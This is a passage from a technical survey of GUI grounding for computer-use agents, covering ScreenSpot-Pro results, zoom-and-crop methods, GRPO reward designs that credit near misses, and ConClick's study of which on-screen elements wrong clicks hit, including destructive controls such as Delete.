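Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against target size on ScreenSpot-v2 for SeeClick, OS-Atlas, UGround and Qwen2-VL. All four did worse as the target's share of the image shrank, so the decline begins well before targets get as small as those in ScreenSpot-Pro. V2P reports the same pattern in GUI-Actor's results on ScreenSpot-Pro.

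One reason is that models lose detail when they can't process the whole screenshot at full resolution. UGround, for example, accepted images of up to 1344 by 1344 pixels, less than a quarter of the pixels on a 4K screen.

Target size explains only some of the misses. OS-Atlas-7B hit 28.1% of text targets but only 4.0% of icons. Li and colleagues point out that professional programs have too many functions to describe them all in words, and that their icons often have specialised meanings that rarely appear in web training data. A model that doesn't know what an icon means can click precisely and still hit the wrong one, so a low score on ScreenSpot-Pro only partly measures how well a model aims.

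### From 18.9% to 92.7%

OS-Atlas-7B had the highest score in the first results, at 18.9%, followed by UGround at 16.5%. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest general models, scored 0.8%. A search method that Li and colleagues built around OS-Atlas-7B raised its score to 48.1% without further training. Later, *AdaZoom-GUI* reported 72.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Fortune (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The results that OpenAI published with it include three ScreenSpot-Pro scores, all without tools:

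| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | Instructions missed, out of 1,581 |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% | about 1,282 |
| OS-Atlas-7B with the search method | 48.1% | about 820 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.7% | about 432 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | about 365 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% | about 201 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | about 115 |

Astra made fewer than a third as many errors as Sol. The score for Claude Fable 5 comes from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as the same model with fewer safeguards.

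An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already reached 92.8% in April 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of its *System Card* (2026). The model had tools, including image cropping and a Python sandbox (*Section 6*), so it could enlarge part of the screenshot before it answered. Astra got almost the same score from a single image.

Small differences between published scores mean little. With 1,581 instructions, Astra's score has a 95% margin of sampling error of about ±1.3 points. Test conditions also vary. OpenAI reports each model's best result at any effort setting, while the official *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* uses greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. The leaderboard was last updated in September 2025.

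The remaining 115 misses are a 7.3% miss rate, which would still matter in a long task. If misses were independent, an agent with that rate would have a 53% chance of at least one misclick in ten clicks. The rate should be lower on ordinary screens, where targets are larger, and for agents that can zoom in. Some of the 115 may also be clicks that would have worked but fell outside the annotated box.

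### Zooming in before the click

Many methods developed for ScreenSpot-Pro give the model a second look at an enlarged crop, as R-VLM did. To see why this helps, suppose a program shrinks a 4K screenshot to 1280 by 720 and the model's error has a standard deviation of 3 pixels in the smaller image, which is 9 pixels on the screen. If the model aims at a 16-pixel icon with an identical neighbour 4 pixels away, it will hit the icon 39% of the time and the neighbour 5.7% of the time, according to the formulas from the Delete button illustration.

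If the program instead sends a 1280 by 720 crop at full resolution, the 3-pixel error stays at 3 pixels on the screen. The hit rate rises to 98.5%, and the chance of hitting the neighbour falls to about one in 32,000. These figures assume that the crop contains the target and that the model aims at the right icon. If the model has mistaken Delete for the target, a closer view may correct the mistake or may only make the click on Delete more precise.

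Li and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the crop, all with OS-Atlas-7B:

- Splitting the image into quarters, keeping the quarter that contains the prediction and repeating this for three rounds gave 31.0%.
- Cropping to half the width and height around the prediction, also for three rounds, gave 31.9%.
- Cropping once, to 1024 by 1024 pixels around the first prediction, gave 40.2%.

The single crop probably did best because it kept more of the target's surroundings. Three halvings reduce a view 3840 pixels wide to 480 pixels, and when Li and colleagues used a single crop of similar size, 512 by 512, accuracy was only 25.1%. The best crop size also depends on the model. UGround was most accurate, at 28.8%, with crops of 768 by 768.

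A single crop can't correct a first guess that is far off. In one example, the instruction was to delete a file or folder, and the Delete button was in an open file manager window. The first guess was so far from the button that the second guess, made from the crop, landed on a file tab in a code editor in the background.

ScreenSeekeR, the search method that reached 48.1%, doesn't start from a single guess. GPT-4o reads the instruction and names areas of the screen where the target might be, along with controls that are likely to be near it. OS-Atlas-7B finds each of these on the screenshot and draws a box around it. The program enlarges the small boxes into candidate areas and ranks them by how many boxes lie near their centres. Each box inside an area adds

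exp(−[(x′ − 0.5)² + (y′ − 0.5)²] / (2 × 0.3²))

to that area's score, where x′ and y′ give the position of the box's centre within the area, from 0 to 1. A box in the middle adds 1, and one at the middle of an edge adds 0.25. The program searches the best areas first and can divide them further. Once an area is small enough, OS-Atlas-7B picks the target and GPT-4o checks the answer. In the file manager example, the search found the open window, then the action bar at its top and finally the Delete button.

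Likely neighbours help the search because interfaces follow conventions. Li and colleagues give the example of a "new" button, which typically appears near a "delete" button. This convention helps the search find "new", but it also puts a destructive control beside it. Without the neighbour step, accuracy fell from 48.1% to 46.4%.

### When zooming helps and when it hurts

Zooming can lower accuracy on easy screens. The 4-billion-parameter model in *AdaZoom-GUI* scored 94.3% on ScreenSpot-v2 without zooming, but 91.6% when the program always zoomed in. The screenshots have a low resolution, so enlarging them adds no detail, and cropping them removes context.

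AdaZoom-GUI therefore has the model predict a click point and a bounding box, and zooms in only if the box is small. A box counts as small if one side is below a low threshold and the other is below a higher one, so a long, thin menu item can qualify. With this rule, the model scored 94.5% on ScreenSpot-v2, about the same as without zooming. On ScreenSpot-Pro, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 70.6%. For icons in office software it rose from 20.9% to 66.0%, though the benchmark has only 53 such icons.

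In the same system, a much larger model can rewrite the instruction before the small model looks for the target. For example, "launch a new file explorer" might become an instruction to click the "New Window" option. The larger model can also add details of the control's appearance and position.

| ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy | Original instruction | Rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|
| One look | 61.6% | 69.7% |
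| Zoom for small boxes | 70.6% | 76.8% |

Zooming and rewriting the instruction each add several points even when the other is already in use, so they must correct partly different errors. Zooming probably helps mostly when the model picks the right control but misses it, and rewriting mostly when the model picks the wrong control. These effects overlap, because a rewritten instruction that mentions the top right corner also helps the model aim.

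### GUI-C² and the wrong box

*GUI-C²* also has the model predict a point and a box together, but it can zoom in twice. The point determines the click and the centre of any crop, while the box only determines whether to crop:

1. The model looks at the full screenshot. If its box covers less than 3% of the image, the program crops to 70% of the width and height around the click point.
2. The model predicts again. If the new box covers less than 1.5% of the crop, or touches the crop's edge, the program crops again, to half the width and height.
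3. The program clicks the point from the last look that produced a valid answer.

After both crops, the model sees about 35% of the screen's width and height. The 3B version of GUI-C² scored 46.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro and took 3.05 seconds per instruction. A version without cropping scored 37.0% and took 1.5 seconds. A single crop to 40% of the width and height gave 41.4%. Two crops probably worked better than one because the model could correct its aim after the first crop, while about half of the screen was still visible.

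Other ways of controlling the crop did worse. When the model decided whether to crop, accuracy was 43.5% and each instruction took almost 25 seconds. Adjusting the crop's size to the predicted box, much as Park and colleagues did in R-VLM, gave 43.8%. In GUI-C², then, the box was more useful for deciding whether to crop than for estimating the target's size.

But the trigger fails when the box is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a misleading screenshot led the model to predict the wrong box, so the program skipped both crops and clicked in the wrong place. *GUI-C²* calls this a current limitation but doesn't report how often it happens.

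This kind of failure is easy to recognise on ScreenSpot-Pro because the average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, and the program clicks without cropping only if the predicted box is more than 40 times that size. When that happens, the predicted box is probably wrong. A developer who knows that the controls are small could crop every time or treat an unusually large box as a warning. On ordinary screens, a large box may be correct because some buttons are large.

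If a small box is in the wrong place, the program zooms in on the wrong control, because the crop rule doesn't check whether the control in the box matches the instruction. The model then has to detect the mistake from the closer view. The first crop is large enough that the right control will often still be visible. But on a 4K screen the second crop extends only 672 pixels to the left and right of the click point, so the model can't select a target beyond that range.

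### The same pages at a different zoom

A benchmark with only one version of each screen can't test whether a model would still find the control after a redesign. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 390 steps from saved web pages, taken from the Mind2Web dataset rather than ScreenSpot. It rendered each page in its original form, at 70% browser zoom, with smaller text, and in a new visual style with the buttons reordered.

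The experiment tested the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL and two other 7B models based on it, UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1. Each model received two kinds of instruction. A direct instruction names the target, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational one describes the target's position relative to another element, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'".

| Model | Direct, original page | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original page | Relational, 70% zoom |
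|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |

The 70% zoom lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models memorising where controls usually are, and they saw some clicks land where the target had been at the original size. But the zoom also shrinks every control to about half its area, so smaller targets may explain part of the drop.

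Rewording the instructions had a much larger effect than any change in appearance. On the original pages, accuracy was 27 to 56 points lower with relational instructions than with direct ones. This matters for agents because describing a control's location is a common way to distinguish it from similar ones. In one failure, a model correctly named the link to the left of "Side effects" in its written reasoning but then clicked a link on the right.

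The new visual style lowered average accuracy by only 1.2 points, but it changed the outcome of about 15% of clicks. Across all models and settings, 378 of 4,680 clicks went from correct to wrong, and 320 went from wrong to correct. A developer who has checked that an agent reliably avoids a site's Delete button can't assume it will still do so after a redesign, even if its overall score stays the same.

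Training on altered pages didn't fix the problem. Wang and colleagues trained small add-on weights for UI-TARS-1.5 on about 25,000 examples from their own pipeline. The model's accuracy on the original pages, averaged over both kinds of instruction, fell from 63.3% to 61.4%, and it remained just as sensitive to the 70% zoom. Training the whole model or using reinforcement learning might work better. They didn't test frontier models, so it's unclear how much of this weakness remains in a model like Astra.

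### What ScreenSpot-Pro leaves out

ScreenSpot-Pro tests one click on one static screenshot, so it doesn't measure how well a model recovers from a mistake. A running agent would see the result of its click and could undo a mistake or try again, as some of the agents in OSWorld did. It might also make things worse by opening panel after panel, like the agent in Avantage.

Every instruction in the benchmark has exactly one target on the screen, so a model that declines to click when the target is uncertain scores zero, the same as one that clicks the wrong control. Some models do have a way to decline, such as AdaZoom-GUI, whose prompt calls for a click at (0, 0) if the target doesn't exist. This is safe only if the program recognises that answer and doesn't send it to the mouse.

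ScreenSpot-Pro scores every miss as zero, even if the click lands on a destructive control. The annotators drew a box around the target only and didn't record which neighbouring controls would delete, send or overwrite something, so the published scores can't distinguish a click on empty background from a click on Delete. ConClick, a later benchmark, examines what wrong clicks land on.

The difference could easily reverse a ranking. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a harmless miss counts as 1 point of damage and a click on a destructive control counts as 100. If all of Claude Fable 5's 201 misses were harmless, its total would be 201. If one of GPT-6 Astra's 115 misses hit a destructive control and the rest were harmless, its total would be 214, so it would have done more damage despite its higher benchmark score.

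## GUI-G² and the choice of training reward

ScreenSpot-Pro scores every miss as zero, and so does the simplest training reward. Other rewards give partial credit for near misses, so a model can also learn from failed clicks. GUI-G², a method from Zhejiang University and Ant Group, assigns this credit using a bell curve centred on the target. The credit depends only on the click's position relative to the target, so a click on a neighbouring Delete button can still receive much of it.

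### How GRPO learns from a group of clicks

Like most recent methods for training models to click, GUI-G² uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. As in the reinforcement learning described earlier, the model answers each instruction several times, often eight. GRPO turns the reward rᵢ of each answer i into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

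Training makes answers with a positive advantage Aᵢ more likely and answers with a negative Aᵢ less likely. GRPO also limits how far a single update can change an answer's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and two of eight clicks hit. The hits each get an advantage of +1.73, and the misses each get −0.58. If all eight miss, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from them, whether the clicks were three pixels off or on the wrong side of the screen.

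Such groups are common on hard targets. A model that hits a target on 10% of its attempts will miss on all eight attempts 43% of the time. Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *UI-AGILE*, using a training run that processed two examples per step. In the first pass through the data, only 61.8% of steps produced at least one hit on each example. In the other 38.2%, one or both examples produced only misses, so between 19.1% and 38.2% of all examples would have taught the model nothing.

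Sampling more answers helps only up to a point. *FDC-Ground*, by Zeng, Li and colleagues, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model given 32 attempts at each instruction missed the target every time on 22% of the instructions.

### A bell curve over the target

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, trained the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL on about 100,000 examples. The model outputs a bounding box, and the centre of the box is the click. The first part of the reward, the point term, is the formula that Li Chen and colleagues later used in WinDOM:

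R = exp(−½[(Δx/σₓ)² + (Δy/σᵧ)²])

As before, Δx and Δy are the click's distances from the target's centre, and σₓ and σᵧ are half the target's width and height. Because the reward curve widens with the target, a click 10 pixels to the side of the centre gets a reward of 0.97 on a button 80 pixels wide but 0.46 on a 16-pixel icon.

The bell shape is based on how people tap. In Android in the Wild, a dataset of phone use, Tang and colleagues found that taps cluster around the centre of a control and thin out towards its edges. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, had collected human taps for AppCopilot on the grounds that people tap anywhere within a control. Both can be true, but how often people tap a spot doesn't determine whether a tap there works.

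The second part of the reward, the coverage term, compares the predicted box with the true one. It turns each box into a bell curve of matching size and measures how much the two curves overlap. If s is the spread of the predicted box's curve, σ that of the target's and Δ the distance between their centres, the overlap along one axis is

√(2sσ / (s² + σ²)) × exp(−Δ² / (4(s² + σ²)))

The coverage term multiplies the horizontal and vertical values. A box with the right centre but half or twice the target's width and height gets 0.8. The full reward is the sum of the two terms, with a maximum of 2.

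### What a click on Delete earns

In the earlier illustration, Cancel and Delete are each 80 by 32 pixels and 8 pixels apart. With Cancel as the target, the standard deviations are 40 pixels horizontally and 16 vertically. A click at the corner of Cancel is one standard deviation from the centre both horizontally and vertically, so the point term is exp(−1), or 0.37. A click 48 pixels to the right of the centre is at the edge of Delete, but its point term is higher, at exp(−½ × 1.2²), or 0.49. Clicks at the same height within the first eight pixels of Delete all score higher than a click at the corner of Cancel.

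The coverage term doesn't correct this. If the predicted boxes have the right size, it gives 0.78 for the corner and 0.84 for the edge of Delete. A box drawn exactly around Delete doesn't overlap Cancel but still scores 0.55. Doubling that box's width and height raises the score to 0.63.

GRPO can strongly reinforce clicks that earn only this partial credit. Suppose all eight clicks miss Cancel. Two land 52 pixels to the right of its centre, on Delete, and six land 40 pixels below its centre, on empty background. The point term gives 0.43 to the clicks on Delete and 0.04 to the others. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the clicks on Delete each have an advantage of +1.73, the same as two successful clicks out of eight would each get under the all-or-nothing reward.

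The effect should matter mostly early in training, because once the model produces any clicks near the centre of Cancel, they score higher than clicks on Delete. A corner of the target also scores below the neighbour's edge only when the gap between the two elements is less than about a fifth of the target's width. The effect therefore doesn't arise for 16-pixel icons set 4 pixels apart, where random scatter is most dangerous.

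### What the ablations show

Tang and colleagues trained the model with parts of the reward changed or removed and tested each version on ScreenSpot-v2:

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 88.8% |
| 1 if the box's centre hits the target, otherwise 0 | 87.4% |
| 1 if IoU is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 85.8% |
| Both all-or-nothing rewards | 86.5% |
| Gaussian reward, but 0 outside the target | 88.4% |
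| Gaussian reward with the same spread for all targets | 87.8% |
| Coverage term only | 90.2% |
| Point term only | 92.1% |
| Point and coverage terms | 93.3% |

Most of the Gaussian reward's gain over the simple hit reward comes from rewarding misses as well as hits. A Gaussian that stops at the target's edge gains only one percentage point, and extending it beyond the edge adds another 4.9.

On ten hard instructions that the model initially got wrong, the average distance from the target fell from 290 to 150 pixels during training with GUI-G²'s reward. With all-or-nothing rewards, it fluctuated between 200 and 400 pixels. The coverage term may account for much of this progress, because it shrinks more slowly with distance than the point term. For a box of the right size centered 290 pixels to the side of the center of an 80-pixel-wide button, the point term is about four trillionths, while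 the coverage term is 0.0014.

The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of all-or-nothing rewards, since all three versions trained on them scored below the original model. Tang and colleagues also trained a model with random rewards between 0 and 1, and it scored 87.9% after 3,000 steps, slightly more than the model rewarded for hits. This suggests a problem elsewhere in the training setup. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, an all-or-nothing point-in-box reward worked better than the three alternatives, including one that gave partial credit for overlap.

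The smaller differences may be noise. One variant is described as having a spread of half the target's width and height, the same as the main method, but it scored 91.4% and the main method scored 93.3%. If the description is right, two runs with the same spread differed by 1.9 points, more than the 1.2 points that the coverage term adds.

A much wider curve, with a spread of twice the target's width and height, reached 92.9%. Under that reward, the point term would be 0.86 for a click on the exact centre of Delete.

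Requiring the model during training to reason in writing before it answered lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 88.7%, an effect almost as large as that of the choice of reward.

Icons accounted for 63 of the 82 errors that Tang and colleagues counted on ScreenSpot-v2. They conclude that the main obstacle is understanding what a control does, not placing the click. A distance reward can't directly teach a model what a control does, and it gives a click on the wrong icon more reward the closer that icon is to the right one.

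### Rewards that keep hits above misses

SE-GUI also gives credit everywhere on the screen, but it adds a bonus for hits. *Enhancing Visual Grounding for GUI Agents via Self-Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the click's distance d from the target's centre by d_max, the distance from that centre to the farthest corner of the screen. The reward is (1 − d/d_max)², plus 1 if the click is inside the target.

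In UI-AGILE, the reward for a click is 2 at the target's centre, falls towards the edges but stays above 1, and is 0 outside the target. Lian and colleagues wanted the model to click near the centre, and an all-or-nothing reward gives the same score to a click on the very edge.

For Cancel in the middle of a 1920 by 1080 screen, the rewards are:

| Where the click lands | Point-in-box | GUI-G² point term | SE-GUI | UI-AGILE |
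|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of Cancel | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Corner of Cancel | 1 | 0.37 | 1.93 | Between 1 and 2 |
| Edge of Delete, 48 pixels to the right | 0 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Centre of Delete, 88 pixels to the right | 0 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Empty background, 48 pixels to the left | 0 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0 |

Tang and colleagues criticise SE-GUI because its reward jumps at the target's edge. But GRPO only compares the scores of sampled answers, so it doesn't require a smooth reward, and the jump keeps the score of every hit above that of every miss. The jump doesn't help when all the sampled clicks miss. A click on the edge of a nearby Delete button then still scores higher than a harmless click farther from the target.

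In SE-GUI's own test on ScreenSpot-Pro, a model trained with the distance reward scored 40.0%, compared with 35.8% for one trained with an all-or-nothing reward. The distance reward raised accuracy on computer-aided design software from 14.8% to 36.4% but lowered it by two to four points on creative and scientific software. Removing vague instructions, inaccurate boxes and very easy tasks from the training data added 8.7 points under either reward, about twice the gain from changing the reward.

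When every answer in a group misses, UI-AGILE makes the task easier by cropping the screenshot to a smaller area that still contains the target. The model then tries again, up to four attempts in total. The crop isn't centred on the target, because the model could then learn just to click the middle. Lian and colleagues report that cropping improved the 3B model's ScreenSpot-Pro result by 12.4% and that the centre-weighted reward improved it by 10%, though both figures appear to be relative. The method lets a model learn from hard examples without rewarding clicks on the wrong element, such as Delete.

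FDC-Ground keeps a distance reward but filters the clicks. Zeng and colleagues noticed that many clicks outside the target still had positive advantages, so training made them more likely. When a group contains both hits and misses, FDC-Ground discards misses with a positive advantage and hits with a negative one. They report that this raised accuracy by 5.9% over standard GRPO. The filter doesn't apply when every click misses, so the two clicks on Delete in the earlier example would keep their advantage of +1.73.

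### GUI-G1 and the size of the box

When a model outputs boxes, the reward can also change their size. *GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared a hit reward, which gives 1 if the box's centre is inside the target, with a reward equal to the box's IoU with the target. Training with the hit reward raised accuracy but shrank the boxes, and their overlap with the targets eventually fell. Training with the IoU reward improved overlap but made the boxes larger and lowered accuracy.

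IoU can favour large boxes. Suppose the model draws a box of the right size for an 80-pixel-wide button, but 20 pixels too far to the right. The IoU is 60/100, or 0.60. If the model widens the box to 120 pixels around the same centre, the box covers the whole button and the IoU rises to 80/120, or 0.67. The reward therefore increases even though the click point, at the centre of the box, stays the same.

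Zhou and colleagues added a third reward for the position of the box's edges. Each edge scores 1 minus its error, as a fraction of the screen's width or height, and the reward is the harmonic mean of the four scores. With all three rewards, accuracy and IoU improved, and the boxes came closer to the right size. With the edge reward alone, the model stopped producing answers in the correct format. They suspect that this reward gives bad answers too high a score. On a screen 1920 pixels wide, a box drawn exactly around Delete instead of Cancel would score 0.98.

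A distorted box matters only if the program uses more than its centre, as in *GUI-C²*, where the box controls zooming and has its own IoU reward.

### Evidence that a simple reward is enough

Alibaba's MAI-UI models, released in December 2025, use the plain point-in-box reward and a check that the answer has a valid format. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that dense rewards, which give partial credit, "yield similar performance", but gives no figures for this comparison. The MAI-UI models' best results were 96.5% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 67.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro without zooming, compared with 93.3% and 47.5% for GUI-G². However, they had the advantage of a newer base model, and the largest has 235 billion parameters.

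The model's starting ability may explain the conflicting results. MAI-UI had supervised training on clicking before reinforcement learning. If a model already hits a target half the time and its attempts are independent, all eight attempts in a group miss only once in 256 groups, so partial credit can help only a little. A weaker model, or one that trains on harder examples, has more to gain from partial credit.

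Results from different teams also suggest that the exact reward formula matters little. In the conference version of *GUI-G2* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a 3B model scored 37.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro. On the same base model, UI-AGILE reached 37.9%, GUI-G1 37.1% and SE-GUI 35.9%. InfiGUI-R1, which uses all-or-nothing rewards for hits and overlap, reached 35.7%. The training sets ranged from about 3,000 to 100,000 examples, so these scores can't rank the rewards, but all five fall within 2.2 points.

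*GUI-AC* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which one 3B model was trained on phone screens, then desktop screens, then web pages. On ScreenSpot-v2, the model scored 73.6% before training, 78.9% after training with a mix of SE-GUI's distance reward and IoU, and 80.3% with GUI-G². It reached 85.1% with the paper's own method, also called GUI-AC, which changes how strongly each answer affects the update, for example by allowing larger increases in the probability of rare successful clicks.

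GUI-G² did much worse in a second test, in which the model trained on ordinary web pages and then on high-resolution ones. It scored 16.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, barely above the untrained model's 16.1%. Lin and colleagues didn't test a plain point-in-box reward, so we can't tell from their results whether partial credit was necessary.

Changing which clicks count as correct may not matter much either. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) compared a box reward with one based on what the click does and found no stable difference across three training runs.

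### A penalty for destructive controls

None of these rewards treats a click on a destructive control as worse than a click on empty background. *GUI-C²* and *AdaZoom-GUI* score only the format, the click and the box. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) adds up five rewards, including one for a correct final click and one for the overlap between its crops and the target, but none of them depends on what a wrong click hits. GUI-AC strengthens the correction for some misses by up to 20%, but only according to how confident the model was.

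A penalty would be easy to add if the training data marked destructive controls. Suppose the reward is 1 for a hit, 0 for a harmless miss and −1 for a click on Delete. In the group with two clicks on Delete and six on the background, each click on Delete would have an advantage of −1.73 and each click on the background +0.58. The model would learn to avoid Delete even though none of its clicks hit Cancel.

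The size of the penalty needs care, because GRPO rescales every group. Take a group with one hit, six harmless misses and one click on Delete:

| Penalty for Delete | Advantage of the hit | Advantage of a harmless miss | Advantage of Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.00 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 100 | +0.40 | +0.37 | −2.65 |

The earlier illustration assumed that a destructive click is 100 times as bad as a harmless miss. Using that ratio in the reward would make the model avoid Delete, but in this group it would encourage harmless misses almost as much as hits. A moderate penalty would better balance avoiding Delete with preferring hits to harmless misses.

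A penalty could also train a model to aim slightly away from a dangerous neighbour, as people did in the touch-screen experiments. Rewards that peak at the centre discourage this a little. For the 16-pixel icon, the 2-pixel shift that cut the expected loss by more than a third would lower GUI-G²'s point term from 1 to 0.97. A point-in-box reward would be the same for both positions.

The necessary labels may be available. Yuan and colleagues note that grounding datasets typically come from accessibility trees or web page code, which usually describe the neighbouring controls too. But some entries have only generic names such as "PushButton", and some boxes belong to controls that aren't visible on screen. A program that relied on those names to find destructive controls would miss some of them. Training against all distractors, as *ConClick* does, removes the need to identify the destructive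 ones.

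## ConClick: what wrong clicks land on

A penalty for clicking destructive controls is useful only if misses often land on controls. *ConClick* checked this by recording what was under each miss in 161,640 clicks from ten models. Most misses hit another element, usually one well away from the target. *ConClick* then trained a model to prefer the target over elements that other models had clicked by mistake.

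### Sorting the misses

The ten models, which include GUI-Actor, V2P, SE-GUI and GUI-G², each have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The team tested them on four benchmarks (ScreenSpot-Pro, MMBench-GUI L2, UI-Vision and OSWorld-G) and on 5,000 held-out examples from the Click100K training collection. To find out what each wrong click had hit, the team ran the second version of OmniParser on every screenshot. A wrong click inside a detected box counts as an element error, and any other wrong click counts as a background error.

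Each miss is also classed as near if it falls inside a rectangle centred on the target and three times its width and height, and as far otherwise. For the 80 by 32 pixel Cancel button in the earlier illustration, the rectangle extends 120 pixels to either side of the centre and covers most of the neighbouring Delete button. For a 16-pixel toolbar icon, it extends only 24 pixels. A click on the middle of the next icon is then near, but a click on the icon after that, only 40 pixels away, is far.

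### Where the misses landed

Averaged over the ten models, 74% to 88% of wrong clicks landed on another element, depending on the dataset. For individual models on individual datasets, the range was 64% to 95%. Far elements were the largest class in all 50 combinations of model and dataset.

If the misses had been spread evenly over the screen outside the target, a median of only 22.7% to 39.3% would have hit an element. This comparison is weak because models rarely aim at blank areas. In a grid of 16-pixel icons set 4 pixels apart, the icons cover 64% of the space, so random scatter within a toolbar would usually hit one. Scatter explains the far errors poorly, though, because with the 8-pixel error assumed earlier, a click aimed at the centre of an icon strays more than 24 pixels sideways only about once in 370 attempts.

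The paper gives the near-element rates only in a chart, but its other figures set an upper limit on them. Wrong-element clicks always landed on far elements more often than near ones, so near elements account for less than half of these errors. Qwen3-VL-8B hit a wrong element with 33.8% of its clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro, so its near-element rate there must be below 17%. Near misses are probably not rare, though, since a tenth of GUI-AIMA's clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro missed by no more than a patch.

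Misses were also denser close to the target. With e for the share of misses inside the rectangle and a for the rectangle's share of the screenshot, the paper calculates

R = (e/a) / ((1 − e)/(1 − a))

R was at least 2.7 for every model and dataset, whether the rectangle was two, three, four or five times the target's size. Most misses can still be far misses because the far area is so large. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot and the rectangle about 0.63%. If a quarter of the misses fell inside the rectangle, R would be about 53, even though three-quarters of the misses would be far.

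### How reliable the element counts are

All these figures depend on the detector. Two annotators inspected its output on 100 screenshots, and on 87 of them at most 5% of the detected elements were false. They didn't count controls that the detector missed. A click on a missed control counts as background, which makes the element share too low.

A bigger problem for estimating damage is that the detector also boxes plain text. A click on a heading or a line of a document counts as an element error, even if nothing there responds to clicks. So the 74% to 88% range doesn't measure what proportion of misses triggered something, and that proportion could be much lower on screens full of text.

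Some element errors may not be real errors. The team gave Gemini 3.5 Flash 500 of them, with the target and the clicked element marked, and asked which fitted the instruction. It chose only the target in 94% of cases. The other 6% include wrong annotations, unclear instructions and elements that would have worked equally well. *Right Click, Wrong Box* found a considerably higher share of working alternatives on web pages, but even if that share applied here, most errors would still be element errors.

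### Different models, same wrong element

The models often made the same mistake. At least two models clicked the same distractor in 55% to 79% of the examples that two or more got wrong, depending on the dataset. At least five clicked the same distractor in 13% to 28% of the examples that five or more got wrong.

Coincidence could account for part of the first result. If ten models each picked one of 100 elements at random, at least two would pick the same element 37% of the time. But five would pick the same element only about once in 400,000 attempts, so the second result needs another explanation.

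Models may make the same wrong clicks because they inherit the same confusions from a common parent. GTA1, UI-TARS-1.5 and GUI-G² all descend from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Wang and colleagues note that GTA1 was built on UI-TARS-1.5. The design of the screens may also contribute. In their tests on altered web pages, Wang and colleagues saw models click the label "First Name" instead of the field below it, apparently because the words matched. They also describe a model confusing the formula bar in Google Sheets with the browser's search bar, since both are white rectangles near the top of the screen.

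Other weaknesses differ from model to model. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) moved the same target around the screen and found that each model had its own blind zones, where it did worse. On ScreenSpot-Pro, accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower inside these zones than outside them, averaged over five models. A second model could help with these errors, but it would help less with a shared distractor, because both models may pick the same wrong button. The same applies to AppCopilot's voting scheme.

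### Wrong choices and small offsets

If most wrong clicks come from choosing the wrong target, only a minority come from missing the right one by a few pixels. More precise coordinates or a wider gap between Cancel and Delete would do little to prevent the wrong choices.

Near misses are still a separate risk. Misses are denser around the target, so a Delete button beside it is more likely to be clicked by mistake than the same button elsewhere. Some near misses may also be wrong choices rather than bad aim. *BAMI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for ScreenSpot-Pro, attributing imprecise clicks to high resolution and ambiguous choices to intricate interfaces.

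The ten models are small and open, and stronger ones might fail differently. *MedSPOT* (Shakeel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5, on medical imaging software, stopping each task at the first wrong click. It classed 97 of GPT-5's 207 failures as confusion between toolbar items, 67 as far misses and only 3 as near misses. No model had more than 11 near misses. However, it put 27 of GPT-5's failures in a separate class for small targets, and some of those may also have been near misses.

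*GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) found more imprecision. It gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, pairs of instructions that differed in one relation, such as whether the target was to the left or right of a named control. Depending on the relation, 60% to 92% of clicks hit neither of the pair's two targets. On 185 human-checked items, Opus hit the correct target 60 times, the other target twice, and neither 123 times.

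Jahin and Parvez attribute most of the errors on artificial screens to slight imprecision, because 60% to 76% of clicks fell within two target diagonals of the target's centre. That limit is generous for small controls. For a 16-pixel icon it is 45 pixels, which is far enough to reach the next two icons along the toolbar.

An earlier study, *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has the same difficulty. It reports that ShowUI-2B hit 75.9% of ScreenSpot's targets and came within a relative distance of 0.05 on another 8.6%, more than a third of its misses. In a test with icons scattered over a desktop wallpaper, many errors fell just outside the target. But the procedure for sorting these errors checks whether a click is close to the target before checking whether it is on another icon, so a click on an adjacent Delete icon could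 count as a slight deviation. *ConClick* avoids this by recording a click's distance from the target separately from what it hit.

### Training against the distractor

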